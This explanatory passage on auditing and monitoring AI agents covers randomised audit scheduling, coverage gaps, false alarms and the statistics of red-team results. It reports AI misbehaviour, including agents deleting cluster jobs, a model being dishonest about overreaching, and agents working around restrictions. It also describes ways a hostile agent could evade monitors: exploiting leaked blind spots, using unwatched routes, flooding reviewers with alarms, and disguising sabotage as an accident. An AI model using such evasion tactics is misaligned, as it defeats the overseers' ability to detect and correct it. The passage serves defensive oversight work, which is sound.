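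The police at Los Angeles International Airport faced much the same problem with vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The airport served 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and there weren't enough officers to cover every road and terminal. According to Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), the police often moved their checkpoints predictably from week to week, so somebody who watched long enough could learn the pattern.

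In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR to schedule the checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that ARMOR assumes an attacker has watched the airport and knows how likely a checkpoint is on each road, but doesn't know where the police will be on a given day. It also allows for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-funded terrorists.

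The designers assigned values to each combination of road and attacker, based on the damage an attack there could do and the chance that a checkpoint would catch it. Heavy traffic lowers that chance. The program then finds the checkpoint probabilities that give the police the best expected result, assuming the attacker chooses the best response to them. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints to place on three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, and road C doesn't. A likely solution would choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and road C 30%, so an attacker risks being caught even on road C.

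People are bad at producing random sequences, so the computer made the random choices. Officers could still force or forbid a checkpoint, for instance if they had specific intelligence. But frequent overrides would bring back a pattern, so ARMOR warned officers when a change conflicted strongly with its probabilities. Officers disliked the first dog schedules because they were so detailed, so the designers switched to looser ones.

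In Pita and colleagues' model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six that were equally likely to go to any terminal. The comparison was bound to favour ARMOR, because they scored both schedules with the values ARMOR had used to find the best one, but it does show how much weighting matters if those values are right. The actual schedules also varied from week to week. For the same shift, the police used one checkpoint 5% of the time in one week and 24% in another.

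The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. The police were pleased with the program and made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car. But Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a controlled experiment. They give no arrest rate for the old checkpoints, and attacks on airports are so rare that they could have learned almost nothing from a year without one. An AI company can get better evidence by having a red team attack two versions of its audit schedule and comparing the results.

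#### Weighting the audits of an AI agent

The payment company could weight its audits in the same way. Suppose an attack gains the agent 3 in a session with access to customer records, 1 in an ordinary coding session and 0.1 in a session that only edits manuals. With a loss of 9 and a detection rate of 80%, the thresholds for deterring attacks are audits of about 31%, 12.5% and 1.4% of these sessions. If the three types make up 10%, 40% and 50% of the work, the company has to audit just under 9% of all sessions. If it audited every type at the same rate, it would have to audit 31% of all sessions to deter attacks on the customer records.

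Anthropic's sampling rate also varies. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, one monitor read 25% of the potentially impactful actions from the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. If an attack takes a single exchange and the monitor detects 80% of the attacks it reads, sampling 0.2% of traffic deters an agent only if the agent would lose at least 624 times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding.

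Longer sessions raise the chance of auditing an attack, because the monitor reads the prompt, which can include the earlier steps. If the monitor samples 0.2% of exchanges and the agent continues for another 100 that all show the attack, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. A company should therefore calculate the chance of auditing an attack at least once, which can be far higher than the share of exchanges it samples.

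### What each source of uncertainty loses in a leak

A company can keep an attacker uncertain by hiding how the monitor works, auditing at random, or using several different monitors. The table compares what happens to each approach if its details leak.

| Source of uncertainty | What leaks | What the company loses | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The monitor's instructions or known weaknesses | Protection against every attack that uses them | Redesigns the monitor |
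| Random audits | The audit shares | Nothing, if it set them for an attacker who knows them | Has nothing to repair |
| Random audits | The list of sessions it will audit | Protection for the sessions not on the list | Makes a new draw |
| Varied monitors | One monitor's blind spots | Protection in sessions that only that monitor reads | Replaces that monitor |

Keeping a monitor's design secret takes little effort and helps. METR's tester needed time and skill to find weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and a less determined attacker might never find them. But the chance of a leak grows over time, and a company may not notice one. If the chance is 3% a month, the chance of at least one leak is about 31% over a year and 52% over two. An AI agent can learn the design just by finding a design document in a folder it can search.

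Anthropic also acknowledges that someone who knew how its monitoring works could plant detailed instructions for evading it in a model's training data, as could an earlier Claude model. The new model would then know how to evade the monitoring without having to work it out. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, but says its defences would be somewhat less effective if it happened. Keeping the design secret is still sensible, as long as the company doesn't assume secrecy when it calculates a miss rate.

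Using several monitors helps to the extent that their blind spots differ. Suppose the company has three monitors that each miss 2% of harmful actions, never the same ones, and picks one at random for each session. An agent that knows all their blind spots still gets through only a third of the time, because the other two monitors catch any action that one misses. Running all three on every session would stop the attack, at about three times the cost. But if all three monitors share even one blind spot, an agent that knows it gets through every time. The overlapping misses of AI code reviewers suggest that monitors often share blind spots.

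A defence does not become stronger just because it changes. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers that adjust themselves while in use. None was significantly harder to fool than a fixed defence, and some of the adjustments weakened the underlying classifier. A company that rotates its monitors should have someone who knows the whole set test them.

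Random audits lose the least effectiveness when details of the monitoring leak, particularly if the company chooses which sessions to audit after they end, so that there is no list for the agent to find while it works. The company has to store the logs where the agent can't change them. The audit also mustn't slow the agent down or alter what it sees, or the agent could learn during the session whether it was safe to attack.

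## How much activity is seen and how many alarms people can check

A company can randomly audit only the sessions it has logged. The payment company might audit 12.5% of its logged sessions and still miss an agent that an engineer started on a laptop without logging. Even when a monitor flags a real attack, reviewers may have to check a thousand false alarms before they reach it.

### Coverage of what?

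Coverage is the fraction of activity that the monitor sees. The monitor's records show how much activity reached it, but the company has to get the total from another source, and the result depends on what it counts, such as sessions or actions. Suppose the payment company runs 90 sessions of 10 actions each and 10 sessions of 400 actions each in a day, and monitors only the short ones. It covers 90% of sessions but 18% of actions, and the long sessions it leaves out give an agent the most opportunities to misbehave.

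Real figures are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's main monitor samples only a quarter of the potentially impactful actions from common coding agents, yet about half of all the text from agent sessions reaches it at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. OpenAI has said that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, while METR estimated in its exercise there that only about 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the more capable models was eligible for monitoring. Both could be right, since coding traffic is only part of agent traffic.

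The same problem affects counts of incidents. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or one in 47,000. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. If most of the runs could not have reached the internet, the rate among those that could would be much higher.

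A company can get the total number of requests from a record kept for another purpose. If it buys access to a model, for example, the supplier bills it for every request. If the bill shows 10 million requests in a month and the monitor received 8.7 million, coverage is 87%, and the company needs to find out why the monitor missed the other 1.3 million.

A company can also estimate how many agent set-ups are missing from its register, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the register lists 900 set-ups, and a search of randomly chosen staff computers finds 200, of which 180 are on the register. This suggests that the register covers about 90% of set-ups, so there are about 1,000 in total and about 100 are unregistered. The estimate will be too low if whatever kept a set-up off the register also hides it from the search.

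### How gaps arise without malice

The largest gap that Anthropic disclosed in August concerned misuse by people, but the same mistake could disable the monitoring of agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer.

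Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Those 1,197 transcripts average about 25 a week. A working filter might have flagged more or fewer, and red-teaming comes in bursts, but eleven months without a recorded flag should have looked odd. To catch this kind of failure, a company can send a harmless test message designed to trigger the monitor each day, through every route by which people or agents use its models, and alert someone if no flag appears. That would probably have exposed the faulty setting within a day.

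Testing would have helped only if Anthropic's human feedback platforms were on the list of routes to test. The contents page of Anthropic's February risk report has headings for monitoring of Claude Code, code changes and security. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which was "very low" in February, to "low". It also believes the discovery makes similar gaps more likely, which seems right.

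Something similar happened with the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, whose permission checks were off because of outdated instructions. In both cases an exemption lasted longer or covered more than it was meant to, and nobody had a reason to revisit it because everything appeared to work. A company can give each exemption an owner and an expiry date, and use separate switches for blocking and logging so that turning off one leaves the other on. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

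### The chance of catching one attempt in several

The calculation for repeated audits also works for monitoring. Let *c* be coverage and *d* the chance that the monitor flags a harmful action that reaches it. If the attempts are independent, each escapes with probability 1 − *cd*, so the chance of catching at least one of *n* is

1 − (1 − *cd*)^*n*.

With *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8, the chance is 72% for one attempt, 92% for two and 98% for three. The table shows how the chance falls as coverage decreases if *d* stays at 0.8.

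| Coverage | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The formula assumes that each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being monitored. Accidental gaps rarely work that way. If the company monitors only nine agents in ten, it misses every attempt by the tenth. The chance of catching a randomly chosen hostile agent is then *c*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*), which is 89% for three attempts and can never exceed 90%, however many attempts the agent makes.

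If the agent can choose the unwatched route every time, the chance of catching it is zero, however many attempts it makes. If there is a 30% chance that a hostile agent knows of such a route and always uses it, the chance of catching it within three attempts falls from 98% to about 68%. Against an agent that does know of the route, monitoring a random 20% of activity on every route works better than monitoring 90% of activity and leaving that route open, because it gives a 41% chance of catching at least one of three attempts.

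The detection chance isn't constant either. In one test Anthropic ran for its April report, the monitor caught 87% of attempts in a set of 20 difficult cases. The rate fell to 63% when the testers put a long stretch of harmless work before each attempt, and to 32% when they added another long stretch after it. Anthropic considers the last figure less relevant to its own system, which checks a long transcript many times as it grows. The drop is still a reason to measure *d* on sessions as long as the real ones.

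#### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's August report relies on an argument of this form. It claims that a model that takes harmful actions will probably try more than once, that many of the attempts will happen in monitored activity, that a monitor will probably flag at least one, and that the company will then probably limit the damage. The argument covers reversible harm from use inside the company, but not diffuse sandbagging.

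These claims depend on one another, so small doubts add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about 66%. Anthropic doesn't give numbers like these, and it may be well over 90% confident in some of the claims.

The claim about where attempts happen depends the most on what an agent chooses to do. Anthropic acknowledged in April that an AI that understood its situation well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic treats the gaps as a fixed drop in the catch rate, which in effect assumes that the formula applies.

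Mowshowitz doubts the argument for another reason. It works only if dangerous behaviour looks different from the misbehaviour the company already sees and tolerates. If reviewers read every week about overeager agents working around restrictions, they may mistake an early step in a real attack for another such case and not respond to the flag.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the monitored agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. People who hear that a monitor is 99.9% accurate tend to assume that an alarm is probably real. They are overlooking how rare harmful actions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

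Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines how the rarity of break-ins affects software that watches computer systems for them. It assumes a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, two-thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than one in 100,000 harmless records, or about 10 a day.

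The table shows the example of a million actions at different false alarm rates, assuming that a person needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.1% | 834 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 19 | 47% | 1.6 |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, checking alarms would take ten or eleven people working full time. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would add one real alarm a day without reducing the workload, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold would leave enough work for one person.

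Harmful actions may be rarer still in practice. In April, Anthropic estimated that its model was dishonest about overreaching, or tried to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million of its outputs. One of the company's monitors flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read. Even if that monitor flagged every such case, those cases would make up at most one in 6,000 of its flags. Many of the other flags will have been justified too. The estimate comes from the company's own monitoring, so it leaves out whatever the monitoring missed.

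A better monitor can give people more alarms to check. Anthropic's switch to a monitor that reasons in writing raised the share of internal traffic flagged from 0.3% to 1%.

### What the filters discard

Anthropic filters the main monitor's flags with a second automated stage. In April this stage discarded 95% of them and summarised the rest, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher.

The second stage also discards real cases. According to Mowshowitz, by August it was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it lost most of the true alarms. He considers this probably acceptable if the losses are random, because enough real cases would still get through for the company to notice a recurring problem. Predictable losses would be much more serious.

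There is some evidence that the alarms dropped by the second stage are predictable. The April report describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on the high-risk pathways. That focus is sensible for a company worried about catastrophe, but it also means that an agent whose sabotage looked like a clumsy accident would have a better chance of getting past the second stage.

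Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise into a day's traffic, and four of the five reached the end. With only five cases, the true rate at which such transcripts reach the end could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic also updated the filters regularly without checking how many real cases each change caused them to miss.

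An operator who uses the formula should therefore define *d* as the probability that a monitored harmful action is flagged, reaches a reviewer and is recognised as harmful. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the second stage keeps 60% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the cases they read. Then *d* is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 43%. If monitoring covers 90% of activity, the chance of catching at least one of three attempts is 77%. The operator would have calculated 99% by counting only the monitor's flags.

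### What a stream of false alarms does to people

Security teams have had this problem for decades. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on interviews with 21 people who work in security operations centres. For many of the alarms they dismissed, the software had detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an employee doing something unusual for work. An analyst who doesn't know the organisation well can't easily recognise these cases. The same will be true of many alarms about agents, so it helps to show reviewers the original request and let them ask the engineer who made it.

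In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2015) used six months of fieldwork in a company's security centre to trace burnout to cycles of problems that made one another worse. Analysts who spend their days on repetitive alarms have little chance to learn or to automate the work, so the alarms stay repetitive and morale falls further. A company might break this cycle by giving reviewers time and authority to fix the monitor.

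Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The study tested volunteers on pictures, not trained analysts on transcripts, but if reviewers of AI agents missed rare items at a similar rate, they would overlook about three of the nine real alarms in the earlier example, even with time to read all 1,009.

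These studies suggest that reducing false alarms is much better than hiring more reviewers. A larger team can check every alarm, but almost all the alarms each reviewer sees are still false.

### Which alarms stop the agent

Companies publish little about how many alarms they get. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from red-teaming, and no real session triggered the highest level. That is about 45 moderate alerts a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts a week that people at Anthropic read. The figures measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, or both companies may have adjusted their filters to what a small team can read.

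OpenAI's monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends, which is fast for offline review. But if the payment agent works for four hours and copies customer records in the first ten minutes, the review could come more than four hours after the copying. OpenAI says faster review could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect.

Response times can mislead in the same way. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but by then the key had given access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. To know how long an attacker has, a company should measure from the first harmful action, which it usually has to identify afterwards from the logs.

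The decision to stop an agent should depend mainly on whether the company can undo the action. The table shows one possible arrangement for the payment agent.

| Alarm | What happens to the agent | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data outside the company, deletes logs or interferes with the monitor | The system blocks the action and pauses the session | Within 15 minutes, at any hour |
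| Changes login rules or permissions in a test copy | It keeps working, but nobody can release the change yet | The same day |
| Makes several unneeded lookups | It keeps working while the running total of evidence grows | When the total passes its limit |
| Does something the monitor can't explain | It keeps working unless the next step is irreversible | Within two days, for a random sample |

Engineers may switch the protection off if it blocks the agent too often. In the example of 1,009 alarms a day, stopping the agent only for the most serious 2% would mean about 20 interruptions a day across the company. People would probably tolerate that, but they would not tolerate a stop for every alarm for long.

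Anthropic recommends a simpler rule for outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The evaluator tells the monitor what the exercise allows, and if a run goes beyond that, the monitor ends it and alerts a person. A narrow, well-defined task makes this easier, because almost anything outside the stated scope is a good reason to stop. An engineer's vague request to "fix the double charge" gives a monitor much less information about what is allowed.

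#### When the queue is full

If 100 alarms a day need human review and the team can check 80, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 days it is 600, and a new alarm waits more than a week. The company needs a rule for handling backlogs in advance, because it is tempting to raise the alarm threshold until the queue looks manageable, and nobody then measures what the new threshold misses.

Anthropic had a related backlog in the spring, when automated checks were flagging faulty training tasks faster than people could assess and fix them. The company froze all changes to those tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. Stopping the source of the alarms is disruptive, but it lets people keep checking to the same standard. An operator could similarly bar agents from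 starting new high-risk tasks while serious alarms have gone unchecked for more than a day.

A hostile agent could also fill the alarm queue on purpose. It might trigger hundreds of harmless alarms on a Friday afternoon, then attack while reviewers work through them. Grouping alarms by agent and pausing any agent that raises too many would limit this and also deal with malfunctioning agents.

### Do reviewers still notice real cases?

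Reading a random sample of unflagged work is a good way to find unexpected problems, but it can't measure how often the system misses rare problems. If ten actions in a million are harmful, someone who reads 1,000 random actions has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. To measure the miss rate, the company has to create test cases and see whether the system catches them.

A red team can insert planted transcripts at two points. Adding them to ordinary traffic tests the monitor, the filters and the reviewers together, while putting them straight into the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. If reviewers recognise 80% of the transcripts placed in their queue but only 40% of those added to ordinary traffic, about half of the transcripts added to traffic never reach a reviewer, and training the reviewers won't change that.

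Two planted cases a week would be 4% of a queue of 50, which adds little work and gives about 100 results a year. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100, their true recognition rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted cases have to resemble real ones closely, and red-team logs are a good source of them. Reviewers should know that the company plants cases, but not which ones. Someone outside the review team should keep the list, so that a planted case doesn't set off a real emergency response and nobody can dismiss a real attack as a test.

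Dismissed alarms need checking too. A second person can reread a random tenth of them without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings after finding that reviewers had wrongly dismissed correct ones about its training tasks. A company could require reviewers who dismiss an alarm to name the legitimate reason for the action and the record that supports it, such as the ticket for the export. For the payment agent, this might take two extra minutes per alarm, which is manageable at 50 alarms a week but impossible at 1,000 a day.

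## What a finished test does and does not prove

If a red team gets customer records out of the payments company unnoticed, the company knows its defence has a weakness. It learns much less if the team tries for three weeks and fails, because the next idea might have worked. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that software has bugs but never that it has none. CSET adds that red-teaming gives only a snapshot of what can happen under particular conditions, though people often treat it as a guarantee of safety.

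Failed attacks are still evidence, and a company can calculate roughly how much.

### What 60 failed attempts show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 5% when *p* is 4.9% and lower when *p* is higher, so if all 60 fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 4.9%. For *n* attempts without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

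Doctors call 3/*n* the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The table shows how slowly the bound falls if one tester makes four attempts a day.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound | Working time |
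|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Two and a half days |
| 60 | 4.9% | Three weeks |
| 299 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About three years |

The 4.9% is an upper bound on how often attempts succeed, not an estimate. An excellent monitor and a mediocre one would get the same bound if both stopped all 60 attempts. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule of three can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. But the company can't rule out a rate of 4.9%, and at that rate an agent that made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

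The usual error bar doesn't help here, because for 0 successes in 60 the textbook formula gives 0% with a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A clean result can be stronger evidence about a failure rate than a single successful attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts to determine whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. No harmful answers would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer would still favour it by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would usually produce around five. Comparing rates in this way matters for frequent, minor harms. For a theft of the customer database, one successful attack settles the question, since an agent that knows a working attack can use it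 again.

### Why 60 attempts may count as six, or as one

One team's attempts are never fully independent. A tester who fails to send records to one file-sharing site may try nine more, and all ten attempts may fail for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when the results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation.

Suppose the 60 attempts are ten variations on each of six ideas. If variations on the same idea always succeed or fail together, the company effectively has six independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 39%. If the correlation between variations on the same idea is only 0.1, the correction used earlier for correlated signs of hostility reduces the 60 attempts to about 32 independent ones, and the bound is about 9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends also fitting a statistical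 model of the groups. But when every attempt fails, the correlation can't be estimated from the results, so the company has to assume a value and should state it.

Kaur also argues for a much stricter count, in which an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the one before, has run one trial. A three-week exercise without a success is then a single failed campaign, and we can say with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of such campaigns would succeed. If three teams worked separately and all failed, the bound would be 63%. The stricter count suits a company that fears a persistent agent, because such an agent would also learn from its failures.

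Published results don't always make clear what was counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many were harmful in total. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response but not the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

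### What kinds of attack the bound covers

The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones the team tried. If all 60 attempts involved sending data over the network, the 4.9% doesn't apply to attacks that use flawed code. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the real rate of harm, because the harm could be concentrated in situations the test rarely reached. An adaptive attacker would look for those situations.

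Tests can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful chatbot prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those users had no hostile purpose, and real attackers may write prompts much closer to those in the collections. Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks that could show whether they do.

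A clean result also means little if the testers would have missed a weakness. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A company can check whether its testers would find weaknesses by planting some in a copy of its system, for example by switching off the monitor on one route. CSET similarly suggests testing an unguarded version of an AI model alongside the guarded one.

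Suppose the testers succeed against 90% of systems that have a serious weakness and 10% of systems that don't. If the company thought its system was 50% likely to have such a weakness, a clean result should lower that to 10%. Now suppose the testers are so good at finding minor faults that they also succeed against 85% of sound systems. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 40%. A high success rate therefore doesn't make a test informative unless it is much higher against weak systems than against sound ones.

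### Estimating what the team has not found

When a red team succeeds, the company also wants to know how many weaknesses are left. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) approached this problem in software testing with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. An insect survey has probably missed some species if many of those it found turned up only once, and it is probably almost complete when nearly every insect caught belongs to a species that has turned up several times.

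The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that a red team's next success will be a new kind of attack. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. If a red team has 40 successes, including eight kinds of attack that appear once, the chance is about 8/40, or 20%. Shuffling the 40 successes into a random order shows why. The last one is of a kind not seen before it only if it is one of the eight, which happens 20% of the time, and the next success should be new about as often.

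The 20% applies to successes, not attempts. If the team needed 200 attempts to get its 40 successes, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of successful attack is 8/200, or 4%.

A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. Suppose the 40 successes cover 15 kinds, with eight seen once and four seen twice. The estimated number of unseen kinds is (39/40) × 8²/(2 × 4), or about eight. Another 40 successes should reveal about five of them, according to a further formula in Böhme's article. That estimate helps a company decide whether to pay for another three weeks. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

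Böhme tried the approach on a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading program, 447 paths through the code had each come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was about 0.8 in a million and the expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes, so a tester could reasonably stop.

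#### When the estimate misleads

A red team's estimate is much less precise than one based on millions of inputs, because a red team has only dozens of successes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the average squared error of a Good-Turing estimate can be as high as about 0.61/*n*. With 40 successes, that is a typical error of about 12 percentage points, so if the estimate is 20%, the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%.

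The estimate also depends on how the company defines a kind of success. If it sorts the 40 successes by the exact commands used, all of them may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. If it sorts them into three broad groups that each appear many times, the estimate is zero. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a practical definition, under which a failure can count as new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't deal with it. A company that sorts successes this way can estimate how likely the next success is to need a fix it hasn't planned.

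Testers' habits can push the estimate in either direction. Repeating one working attack 20 times with small changes makes the search look nearly complete, while never reusing an idea makes it look far from complete, even if few ideas are left. The estimate assumes that the chance of finding each kind of attack stays about the same. Fuzzers also break this assumption, because they build on inputs that worked, but Böhme found that the resulting error shrank as the number of inputs grew. Three weeks of human work may be too short for the error to shrink in the same way. Testers can limit the problem by logging when they repeat an earlier success, so that the company can count those repeats once.

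The estimate also doesn't cover flaws the team could never have found. A team of network specialists, for example, might never find a flaw in the payment code. If a second team with different skills finds mostly new kinds of flaws, the first team's estimate was too narrow to rely on.

Companies also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good. If a company spends 15 days testing and each day calculates a 95% upper bound on the chance of a new kind, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 75%. Li and colleagues developed a bound that stays valid however often a company checks the results and whenever it stops testing. On records of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checks. The basic method assumes the tasks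 are independent draws from one fixed mix. Li and colleagues extend it to tests whose mix differs from real use in a known way, but a human tester following hunches fits neither case well.

Finally, the estimate doesn't measure how serious a new finding would be. If the chance of a new finding is 20%, that finding could be another way to waste computing time or a way to delete the transaction log.

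### What a single published figure means

Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23.0% for the same monitor, depending on how they generated the test attacks (*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026). The 95% intervals for those two rates are 0% to 1.2% and 10.8% to 36.8%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

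A published miss rate therefore describes a monitor together with a set of attacks, and its error bar usually covers only chance variation in which attacks were sampled from that set. If monitoring covers 90% of activity, a single theft escapes about 10% of the time at the lower miss rate and 31% at the higher one. Either figure would be a real measurement, but readers would draw very different conclusions depending on which one a company published.

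Comparing two companies' results is harder still. If one reports a miss rate of 2% and another 12%, the second may have a worse monitor or better testers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which AI system is safer rest on comparing attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. Companies also have an incentive to test lightly, since weaker attacks produce a lower miss rate.

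Knowing how much effort went into a figure helps a reader interpret it. Suppose a monitor misses a red team's best attack 1% of the time after one week of work, 4% after two and 15% after three. The rate was still rising when the team stopped, so 15% is probably not the limit. If the weekly figures were 1%, 4% and 4%, the company would have some reason to think that more of the same work wouldn't raise the miss rate, although a new idea still might.

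The highest figure is the safest default for planning against a hostile agent. A company may have good reason to use a lower one, for instance if the strongest attack relied on something no agent could do. But it should still publish the highest figure and explain why it didn't use it, because any successful attack is easy to dismiss as unrealistic.

### People and automated attackers

Human testing takes a lot of work to repeat. The exercises that METR lists at Anthropic and OpenAI took about 15 and 30 working days of people's time, respectively. The effort needed can also vary widely between systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. If one took a day, the other would take eight working weeks. Those tests concerned safeguards against misuse, not the monitoring of agents,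 but they suggest that a fixed three weeks of testing can be more than enough for one system and far too little for another.

An automated attacker costs more to set up than a human tester but much less to run. Suppose a tester costs $1,500 a day and makes four attempts a day, while an automated attacker costs $30,000 to build and $2 per attempt. Sixty attempts would cost $22,500 with the tester and $30,120 with automation, but 3,000 attempts would cost about $1.1 million and $36,000. Some questions are practical to answer only with automation. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 trials on each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. At four attempts a day, one person would need about seven years to run them.

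The evidence is mixed on whether human or automated searches find worse weaknesses. In the AISI study, a search guided by hand reached a miss rate of 6.4%, while two automated searches reached 20.8% and 23.0%. At Anthropic, though, the best human strategy got past a monitor that stopped 14 of 15 groups of attacks written by AI models. The monitors and the amount of effort differed, so these results don't show that either approach is better in general. The automated searches also took effort, as the AISI researchers had limited success for several weeks.

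Automated attackers can make many attempts without much variety. In a week, Böhme's fuzzer generated 973 million inputs but found only 5,392 different paths, nearly all of them on the first day. A person can read a staff handbook, notice that nobody is on call on Sundays, and try something unrelated to every earlier attempt. AI attackers are much more flexible than a fuzzer but still work mostly within the tools and goals people give them.

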